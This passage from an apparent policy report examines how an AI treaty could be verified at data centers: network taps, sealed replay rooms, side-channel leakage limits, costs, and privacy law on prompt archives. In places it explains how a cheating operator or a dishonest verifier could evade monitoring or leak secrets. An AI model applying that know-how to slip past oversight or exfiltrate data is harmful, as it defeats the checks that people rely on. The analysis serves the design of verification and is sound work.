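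Past use would be the hardest to establish, because inference leaves the weights unchanged. The owner would control any logs of the requests, and no outside equipment would have recorded hashes to check those logs against. Chips designed for a treaty might keep their own activity logs, as Wasil and colleagues propose, but the older chips most likely to escape a count would not. Inspectors could interview staff and look elsewhere for results of the work, such as attack software that resembles the model's output.

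A treaty could reduce the need to prove past use by making possession a violation. MIRI's draft does this for unregistered clusters above the threshold. For smaller sites, the parties would have to ban possession of stolen or unlisted weights, and inspectors would still have to reach the weights before they were removed.

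## What monitoring would reveal of companies' and states' secrets, and what it would cost

Although inspectors who reach a hidden site may not learn enough, the owner of a declared data center will worry that they learn too much, because the monitoring equipment handles or sits next to the owner's most valuable information.

The weights are the most obvious secret. The trillion-weight training run in the earlier examples took 84 million chip-hours, which would cost $168 million at two dollars per chip-hour, and a rival that obtained the weights would pay none of it. Algorithms can be worth as much. A training method that halved the computing needed would save $84 million on each such run, and might take only two or three pages to describe. The serving code determines how many customers each chip can handle, and so what price a company can offer. Companies also want to hide who their customers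 are and how much they use.

For armed forces and intelligence agencies, the main secret at risk is what they ask AI models. The amount of traffic can also be sensitive, since a sudden rise at a military site might show that an operation is near. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a paper by Oxford researchers, assumes that such agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover it. It advises states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment. It also calls for research on data centers built in containers, which a military could move to an undisclosed location while some form of monitoring continued. For AI inside weapons, it expects only limited verification even after five years of serious effort.

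### Who would see what

| Measure | What the verifier learns if it works | What it could expose if its protections failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and electricity meters | The size and growth of each site | The location and layout of sensitive sites |
| Limits on traffic | That traffic stayed below the limit | How busy each rack is |
| Attestation by chips | Hashes of the software and weights | Weights and requests |
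| Network taps | Hashes and the times they arrived | All the traffic that passes |
| Replay in a sealed room | Pass or fail | Weights, serving code and the sampled requests |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a statement is true, and usually the model's structure | Little more, if the mathematics is sound |
| Capability test | A score | Weights, and abilities outside the test |

Zero-knowledge proofs expose the least information, but most current systems for producing such proofs still reveal how many layers a model has and how they fit together. Anthropic withholds this information even from METR.

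Hashes hide the contents of traffic but not its quantity. If each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, a verifier that counts a billion hashes in a day knows that the data center sent about 150 billion tokens. The owner could disguise its sales by adding dummy packets with agreed contents, though it would have to store more data.

Packet sizes can reveal much more. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, by Schneier, quotes research in which an eavesdropper who saw only packet sizes or the number of tokens produced at each step could identify, with over 75% accuracy, which of 50 known requests a user had sent. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. A verifier that receives only hashes of grouped packets doesn't see these sizes, but a tampered tap could pass them on. This is one reason the prover copies and checks everything the tap sends out.

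### Which secrets a slow leak protects

Under Cankaya's limit of about a kilobit per second on hidden leaks, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak from a data center (8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10³ bits per second). The same limit on a replay room would protect the weights equally well. Most other secrets are far smaller, as the assumed sizes in the table show.

| Secret | Size | Time to leak at 1 kbit/s |
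|---|---|---|
| Trillion-weight model | 1 terabyte | 250 years |
| Small specialized model | 3 gigabytes | 9 months |
| Serving code | 50 megabytes | 5 days |
| List of 100,000 customers | 5 megabytes | 11 hours |
| Description of a training method | 4 kilobytes | 32 seconds |
| One request and answer of 1,000 tokens | 4 kilobytes | 32 seconds |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | a quarter of a second |

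A slow channel therefore protects secrets whose value lies in their bulk, which mostly means the weights of large models. Even if a thief could compress those weights a hundredfold, leaking them would still take two and a half years. But the limit would give almost no protection to a training method, a customer list or a military request. To keep a four-kilobyte idea from leaking in full for ten years, the owner would need a limit about ten million times stricter, at one bit every two hours and 45 minutes.

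Cankaya accepts that even a few bits leaked from the replay room could matter, because the verifier's machines there handle weights and customers' text. He thinks the room might need only three racks, so the two sides could guard it far more heavily than a whole data center.

The kilobit figure comes from his survey for MIRI, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), which he based on three weeks of research. The survey covers radio, sound, power cables and cooling pipes, any of which might carry data past the taps. Ordinary walls are not enough to block radio signals, since researchers have used unmodified computer hardware to send 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimeters of concrete.

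The defense relies on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most data a channel can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is signal strength divided by noise strength. To limit a billion-hertz band to 1,000 bits per second, the defender has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Metal enclosures would weaken the signal, and jammers would add noise that the cheater can't predict. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals ten billion times, but an enclosure for AI racks also has to let in power, cables and a lot of air. Cankaya expects states to build a prototype and have experts attack it before they trust the design.

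### Keeping short secrets in

Short secrets need other protection. The designs either keep them away from the verifier's equipment or control exactly what that equipment sends out.

Commitments protect short secrets only if each hash covers enough text to prevent guessing. Cankaya and colleagues consider an attacker whose chip tries 200 trillion hashes per second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each token, there are 1,000⁷ = 10²¹ likely seven-token sequences, and the chip could try about half of them in a month. Trying every likely ten-token sequence would take about 160 million years, so the researchers recommend sending at least ten tokens together or hashing many packets at once.

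The fiber link into Cankaya's replay room carries signals only inward, because the sending end has no receiver and the receiving end has no laser. Verdicts leave on a separate link, and the prover's equipment receives and retransmits each one, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the properties of the light.

A pass or fail carries at most one bit, so 3,200 checks a day could reveal no more than 400 bytes. In practice they reveal far less, because a result that both sides expect contains almost no information. If an honest party fails one check in 100,000, a day's results carry about 0.6 bits on average. However, a verifier that could write its own tests would learn much more, since 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility among a million. The two sides therefore have to agree on the tests as well as the format of the results.

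Proposals differ on where the checking should take place. Cankaya would put the replay room inside the prover's data center, so the records stay on the prover's soil. The Oxford researchers would use a neutral data center that the two sides build and secure together. That might give the verifier more confidence, but the prover would have to send its secrets there in encrypted form and rely on the site's security after they were decrypted.

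Inspectors can also carry secrets out, even if only in their memories. MIRI suggests unannounced visits by teams whose members come from several organizations and watch one another. Inspectors might also take a server to a laboratory and dismantle it to look for hidden parts. The owner would want to remove the drives first, but the inspectors would be looking for undeclared drives, among other things.

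Delaying each check would protect secrets that expire. If inspectors waited six months to replay a military request, the operation it supported might be over. But a training method could still be valuable by then, and a cheater would have six months before anyone looked.

### What nuclear inspectors have achieved

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem if they have to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works. The proposed solution is an information barrier, which consists of equipment and procedures between a detector that collects secret data and a display that shows only an agreed result. *Information barriers and authentication* requires that the barrier release no secret information to the inspectors and that the inspectors be convinced the display accurately reflects the measurement.

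Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, explain why these conditions conflict in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*. If X is the secret and Y is what the display shows, the barrier protects the secret perfectly only when p(X|Y) = p(X), meaning that seeing the display doesn't change the inspector's estimate of the secret. For this to hold, what the display shows must be unrelated to the secret, but facts that identify a warhead are often related to its design.

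In their example, a genuine object contains cesium and either cobalt or yttrium, and its owner wants to hide which. The display shows "valid" if the radiation count falls within a set range and "invalid" otherwise. With only two possibilities, the secret contains at most one bit, but a badly chosen range can reveal nearly 0.8 bits. That is the worst case, and the leak depends on what the inspector already knows. For example, an inspector who knew the object was either a genuine one with cobalt or a fake with yttrium would learn from "valid" that it contained cobalt. A narrower range leaked very little and still helped the inspector recognize a fake.

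An AI verdict could also reveal more than intended. If lawful defensive work also failed a test for banned cyberattacks, the verifier would learn something about that work from every failure at a military site.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked together on warhead verification from 1996 to 2002, and Britain ran its own research from 2000. Engineers have demonstrated several information barriers. But Reinhardt and colleagues note that the inspection rules of New START and its predecessor, START, did not include measurements of actual warheads. Inspectors used radiation detectors only to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear.

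*Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), written by specialists who look for weaknesses in security systems, warns that information barriers and tamper-evident seals are especially likely to make people feel safer without providing real security. Some physicists would avoid relying on electronics to keep a warhead's design secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a proposed test in which a physical process hides the design while still exposing fakes.

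AI verification has one advantage over warhead inspection because a hash can reveal any change to a digital record and several machines can repeat the same computation. But a replay room has to run whole models and judge text, while a warhead detector processes only a few measurements. The history of warhead inspection is therefore more discouraging for the replay room than for the simple taps that supply its data.

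### What it would cost

Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept monitoring only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Storage is the easiest part to calculate. At full speed, the 200,000 chips in the earlier leakage example produce 400 million tokens per second. If each token travels in a packet of 200 bytes, the sum is:

- 400 million × 200 bytes = 80 gigabytes per second
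- 80 gigabytes × 86,400 seconds = about 7 petabytes (7,000 terabytes) a day

That comes to about 2,500 petabytes a year for 200,000 chips, the number used in Cankaya and colleagues' estimate of hidden leaks. The appendix to their paper gives 1,260 petabytes because it is based on 100,000 chips. The smaller site would need 45,000 drives of 28 terabytes each. At their price of €500 per drive, that is €22.5 million, which they put at under 1% of the cost of the data center. The larger site would need 90,000 drives, costing €45 million.

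The real volume should be much lower. Almost all of the 200 bytes is formatting, and an owner that could rebuild the formatting exactly would need to store only the tokens. A year's tokens, at two bytes each, would fit on about 900 drives. The verifier would need fewer than 100 drives for its hashes if each hash covered 150 packets. These prices cover only the drives, and the owner would also have to pay for servers, electricity and spare copies.

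*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that text traffic from 200,000 chips comes to about 600 gigabits per second at the edge of the data center. It calculates that taps made from 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers could handle 100 times as much traffic and would cost $885,000. For comparison, it cites Colossus 1, a data center that the AI company xAI built for about $9.3 billion. Taps inside the data center cost more because the chips exchange far more data with each other than with customers.

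The next table applies the published percentages to a $9.3 billion site. It assumes a replay cluster with 1% of the site's computing power, as in the earlier example, and the 5% slowdown that Thinking Machines reportedly accepts to make its results repeatable.

| Item | Share of the site's cost | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Taps at the edge | 0.01% | $0.9 million |
| Taps on links to storage | 0.3–0.5% | $28–47 million |
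| Taps on links between chips | 0.2–1.5% | $19–140 million |
| Shielding against hidden signals | 0.1–0.5% | $9–47 million |
| Drives for a year of records | about 0.5% | €45 million |
| Replay cluster | 1% | $93 million |
| Extra chips to make up for lost speed | 5% | $465 million |

The total is roughly 7 to 9%, which meets Cankaya's upper target but not his lower one. Lost speed accounts for more than half of it. If the loss of speed is as small as DeepSeek claims, the total falls to between 2 and 4%. These figures exclude the cost of guards and routine inspections. MIRI prices a rack at $4 million, so dismantling ten racks could destroy up to $40 million of equipment each time.

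A breakdown could also be expensive. Holding packets for ten milliseconds would hardly affect users, but a failed gateway would cut them off. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 chips can earn $100,000 a day. At that rate, a fault that disconnected all 200,000 chips would cost the owner over $3 million an hour. He expects spare equipment to make the taps as reliable as the network around them.

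Optical splitters can't tap the copper wires that connect many chips in the same rack, so network equipment makers would have to add a way to copy that traffic. Cankaya expects this to take at least a year before production could start.

### What a trial would have to show

The Oxford researchers think a serious effort could make data center rules verifiable within a few years. Their paper, *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggests that engineers might design, build and install equipment outside the chips in as little as several months, but says many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of fitting taps on a large scale.

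Critics fear that the equipment would be used for espionage. An independent analyst who reviewed the replay scheme in Plan A thinks it would probably leak algorithmic secrets and sensitive text. A contributor to the plan agreed that this could be a problem, but less of one in the plan's default version, in which the two sides would share most of this information anyway. Rival states that refused to share it would need much stronger protection and, judging by Daley's argument, their fear of leaks could make an agreement harder to reach. Owners could also object to refitting every data center and changing its software before anyone has shown that the system works.

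A trial could settle much of this. Cankaya and colleagues say a basic version needs only one server that answers requests, one gateway device and one server that checks the records. To be convincing, the trial would need two teams of attackers. One would play a dishonest owner and try to run an unapproved model undetected. The other would play a dishonest verifier and try to extract a four-kilobyte file of random characters from the replay room. Nobody could guess such a file, so if the team produced it, the room must have leaked. A later trial at a working data center could measure slowdowns and false alarms over several months of ordinary traffic.

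If the file got out, states with military or algorithmic secrets would have good reason to reject replay on the verifier's machines, and would have to rely on zero-knowledge proofs or on replay using the prover's own hardware. If the file stayed in, the evidence would be weaker, because an intelligence agency might succeed where a hired team had failed and would not announce it. Each government would probably want its own agencies to attack a copy of the system before it allowed the real one into its data centers.

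## User prompts and data protection law

Training checks mostly examine material that belongs to a company, such as its code, weights and records. Some inference checks also need prompts, the text that users type into a model, which can describe medical symptoms, legal problems and family disputes. The company that runs the data center must obey the privacy laws of the countries whose people it serves, including countries that never signed the treaty.

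### Which checks need prompts

| Check | Use of prompts |
|---|---|
| Chip counts and electricity meters | None |
| Limits on traffic | None, since the limiter only counts bytes |
| Memory wipes | None, and a wipe erases conversations left in memory |
| Attestation | None, only hashes of software and weights |
| Capability tests | None, because inspectors bring their own tasks |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Only the prover's machines process them |
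| Network taps and replay | The prover stores them all, and machines in a sealed room process a sample |
| Screening for banned uses | Software has to judge what the sampled text means |

Scher and Thiergart discuss inference classifiers, which would have to read users' prompts. These classifiers resemble the filters that AI companies already use to catch forbidden requests. A treaty could instead enforce a list of approved models through attestation, without reading prompts, but this would rely on chips that the two rivals don't both trust.

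Under Cankaya and colleagues' design, the company must keep the full text of its traffic for as long as the treaty requires. Most of the legal problems come from this archive.

### Keeping prompts under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever their data centers are. It would therefore matter even if only the United States and China signed the treaty.

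Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for storing personal data. A legal obligation qualifies only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so an American company that kept records because of a treaty with China couldn't use this basis for its European customers unless the EU or a member state passed a matching law. It could instead claim a legitimate interest, which it would have to weigh against the users' rights, and users could object. Health data and other sensitive categories need a stronger justification, such as explicit consent or a specific law.

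A pending GDPR amendment might help the company. In October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, backed a provision that would presume a legitimate interest for companies that train or use AI, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). The article relies on noyb, a privacy group that opposes the change, and reports that the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position. It is unclear whether the presumption would cover an archive kept for foreign inspectors.

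The GDPR requires companies to collect no more data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. In the earlier reference case, a data center answers 17 billion requests a day and the verifier checks 3,200. The company would have to justify storing more than five million requests for each one the verifier checks. Hashing the archive doesn't solve this problem. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, says in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that anonymizing data while keeping the originals does not help a company meet the storage limit.

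A new EU law requiring the archive might not survive in court. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep records of who contacted whom for six months to two years. The court treated storing the records as an interference with privacy, even if no one looked at them. Those records did not include what people said, whereas an archive of prompts would. The court has since allowed general storage of traffic records for a limited time when a state faces a serious threat to national security. A government might try to extend that exception to dangerous AI, but it would have to explain why it also needed the contents of prompts.

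Users can also ask a company to erase their data. The exception for legal duties again applies only to duties under EU or member-state law. If the company erases the data, the verifier is left with a hash that matches no record, which counts as a failed check under the replay scheme. If the verifier accepts erasure as an excuse, a state could use the same excuse to hide false records. If users erased 1% of their requests, that would be 170 million a day, enough to hide the 10,000 daily requests of the hacking team in the earlier example.

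The last conflict concerns transfers abroad. Companies that send personal data out of Europe most often rely on standard contractual clauses, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*. These clauses require the recipient to contest unlawful government demands, so they make little sense when the recipient is a government. Article 48 of the GDPR also makes a foreign authority's order to hand over data enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement with the EU or a member state. A treaty that the EU joined could meet that condition. A sealed room inside the data center would keep the text from going abroad, but the hashes would still go to the verifier.

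### Whether a hash of a prompt is personal data

The GDPR would restrict the export of hashes only if they were personal data, and they may be personal data for the company but not for the verifier. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced identifying details with codes and passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), such coded data is not always personal data for everyone, because the recipient may be unable to identify the people concerned.

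A hash of a prompt is almost certainly personal data for the company, which holds the prompt and an index linking the two. The verifier has neither, so it has a good argument that the hash identifies nobody, provided that each hash covers text from several users and enough text to prevent guessing.

Several points in the EDPB's draft weaken this argument. The draft lists foreign intelligence agencies among those who might identify people, and notes that domestic law may not restrain them. In one of its examples, a media company shares coded data but keeps the originals on poorly protected servers. The coded data is not anonymous for outsiders who could probably break into those servers. A verifier whose government could hack the prover's archive would be in a similar position.

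The draft also counts any legal right to obtain further information as a means of identification. If the treaty let inspectors read a disputed record at the end of an investigation, regulators could conclude that the hash was personal data from the start. Barring inspectors from ever receiving text would therefore strengthen the legal case for exporting hashes, but it would make disputes harder to settle.

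EDPB (2025) recommended storing only a hash or commitment on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, because neither can identify anyone on its own once the company deletes the original. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, the later guidelines are stricter about hashes. Under those guidelines, a hash without a secret key or added random characters is generally insufficient for a public blockchain, and a hash with either protection is still personal data.

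Even if the hash were anonymous for the verifier, the company would have to tell users about the arrangement. The court held in *EDPS v SRB* that the duty to inform people depends on what the collector knows when it gathers the data, so the duty applies before any transfer.

The EU may still change the rules. The European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data so that information is not personal for a holder that can't identify the person, even if a later recipient could. This would give companies more room to treat hashes as anonymous. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that the proposal went beyond the court's ruling (National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026)). The Council's October position keeps the existing definition and adds an article on when coded data counts as personal,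 according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), but The Paypers, following noyb, describes the same position as narrowing the definition. None of these proposals was law by early November. The EDPB's anonymization guidelines were also still a draft, with public consultation open until 30 October (Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026)).

### China's limits on foreign requests

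Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without government approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law sets the same rule for personal information. A treaty inspectorate might not count as a law enforcement body, but a company facing fines of up to five million yuan would probably ask for approval anyway.

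Hashing user prompts may not exempt them from China's Data Security Law, because that law defines data as any record of information, whether or not it identifies a person. The Personal Information Protection Law excludes anonymized information, so a hash might fall under only the Data Security Law. Separate rules govern state secrets and military data.

These two laws would be less of an obstacle than the GDPR if China signed the treaty, because they allow foreign requests to be handled under international agreements. The Chinese government could approve the export of hashes and the use of a sealed room in advance. Without advance approval, officials could stall an inspection by withholding permission for individual records, and the verifier couldn't easily tell whether they were being cautious or deliberately obstructive.

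### Searches, privilege and health records in the United States

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a treaty can't override it. Under the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, officials ask the owner of a private site for consent to an inspection and seek a warrant if the owner refuses. An AI treaty could use the same procedure for data centers.

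Users have weaker protection than the owner. Since the 1970s, the Supreme Court has held that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company. It made an exception for long-term phone location records in 2018, but it is unsettled how far that reasoning extends to chatbot conversations. The Stored Communications Act bars some online services from giving message contents to outsiders, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers chatbots. Congress would do better to settle these questions in the law implementing the treaty.

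Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications between lawyers and clients out of court, but it can lapse if the client shares them voluntarily. Copying prompts because the law requires it is hardly voluntary, but law firms would still want a rule that inspection never waives privilege. Federal courts can already order that disclosing documents in a lawsuit does not waive it.

Whether the health privacy law HIPAA applies to health records in a prompt depends on who submits them. It covers a hospital that sends a patient's notes to a model, and usually the AI company working for the hospital, but it usually doesn't apply when the patient pastes the same notes into a consumer chatbot. HIPAA allows disclosures that another law requires, so Congress could permit replay by passing a law that requires the disclosure. Companies can also avoid HIPAA's limits by removing 18 kinds of identifying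 details, but that doesn't work for replay because removing a name changes both the hash and the model's input.

A 2025 Justice Department rule restricts certain transactions that would give China access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data, even if the data is encrypted or anonymized. It exempts transactions that an international agreement requires.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

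A copyright dispute has already shown what compelled storage of prompts involves. On 13 May 2025, New York judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted the logs as evidence. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. ChatGPT Enterprise customers and developers with a zero-retention agreement were exempt.

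OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, whose deleted chats normally disappeared within 30 days. Some users tried to join the case, and one argued that the order created a nationwide mass surveillance program. Wang rejected that argument because a private company was holding the data for the limited purpose of a lawsuit. A treaty archive would differ because governments would require it for their own purposes and it might have no end date.

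The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved. While the order was in force, the publishers had asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October, OpenAI proposed to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, but Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026 (Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026)). The article puts OpenAI's archive at tens of billions of logs but also gives the 20 million as 0.5% of it, which would make the total four billion.

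OpenAI argued that a full conversation exposes far more than a single question and answer, according to the French-language report *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance obligeant OpenAI* (2026). Replay raises the same issue because it needs everything that came earlier in the conversation. Judge Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but considered three safeguards sufficient: the small sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting use of the logs. A replay room could use a small sample and operate under such an order, but it could not remove identifying details.

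The dispute over the logs continued in July 2026, when the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversations and hiding its ability to search for their content (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). Moreno (2026) reported in August that OpenAI denied violating a preservation order (*OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). On 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Daily hashes held by someone other than OpenAI could have shown whether any committed logs later went missing.

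### The fear of a standing archive

Privacy advocates worry that a treaty would create a permanent surveillance system. Once every prompt is stored, police, intelligence agencies and litigants can request the data, and hackers can steal it. The OpenAI case supports this concern because the preserved logs included conversations that users had tried to delete.

Designers of verification systems, such as Cankaya and colleagues, reply that the verifier never sees plaintext. If 3,200 of 17 billion requests were checked, someone who sent 20 requests a day would have about a 1 in 700 chance of having one selected in a year.

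If the sealed room works, this addresses the concern about foreign inspectors, but not what the user's own government or a court might do with the company's archive. A treaty could ban other uses of the archive, but a later government could repeal the domestic law that enforced the ban. The added risk is smaller for services that already keep conversations for years than for those that delete them quickly or never store them.

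### Services whose operators can't read prompts

Confidential inference services promise that only the user and the model can read a conversation. Apple makes a similar promise for the cloud servers that handle some AI requests from its devices. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest letting users confirm that the service does not save, copy or log their data in a way that allows later access. A company that keeps such a promise can't also store records for replay.

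In Cankaya and colleagues' design for data centers that encrypt traffic internally, the tap would hash the encrypted traffic, and the prover would store the decryption keys so that the checking cluster could read a record later. But the operator of a confidential service doesn't have those keys. The researchers also note that a prover free to choose its own keys could use them to send hidden messages, and suggest that the prover and verifier generate them jointly. Under their procedure, the verifier's equipment would have the keys too, which would make the promise to users even harder to keep.

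The enclave that runs the model could instead encrypt each record so that only the sealed room could open it. The verifier wouldn't have to trust the enclave, because a false record wouldn't match the hash from the tap, but the company would have to tell users that an inspection room might also process their conversations. Alternatively, the enclave could check its own work and report only the result. This would largely keep the promise, but both states would have to trust the chip. If the treaty exempted confidential services from replay, the verifier could still limit their traffic and count their chips, but it would lose its evidence of individual uses.

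### What the compromises give up

Sampling protects almost all users from having their conversations checked, but it misses small operations for months. Sealed replay keeps text away from inspectors, so a human expert can't examine a strange result without breaking the seal. The GDPR still applies to sealed replay, because the law covers processing by machines as well as by people.

An automated reviewer limited to fixed outputs, such as true, false, unsure and error, restricts how much information about a user can leave the room. But a result of "false" doesn't include any details the accused state could respond to. Because lawful security testing can look like an attack, the verifier would need more detail to tell a violation from a mistake.

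Deletion after a set time would shrink the archive most. The verifier could choose its sample within a day of receiving the hashes, and the company could then delete everything else on its normal schedule. At 3,200 sampled requests a day, the company would hold about 1.2 million requests a year for the verifier instead of 6.2 trillion, plus the earlier text of each sampled conversation and any neighboring text that shared a hash. This would also mostly resolve the conflict with erasure, since only users in the sample would have to wait for their data to be erased. However, the verifier could no longer search old records with better software or trace what else a cheater had done.

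Excluding doctors, lawyers, journalists and other protected users would leave a more dangerous gap, because a state could label its own traffic as theirs. If 5% of a 200,000-chip data center were exempt, those 10,000 chips could hold 625 copies of the one-terabyte model from the earlier examples. The company would also have to collect more personal data to establish who qualified. Serving protected users from separate racks and exempting only their text would be safer, because inspectors could still count the chips, limit the traffic and check which weights the racks loaded.
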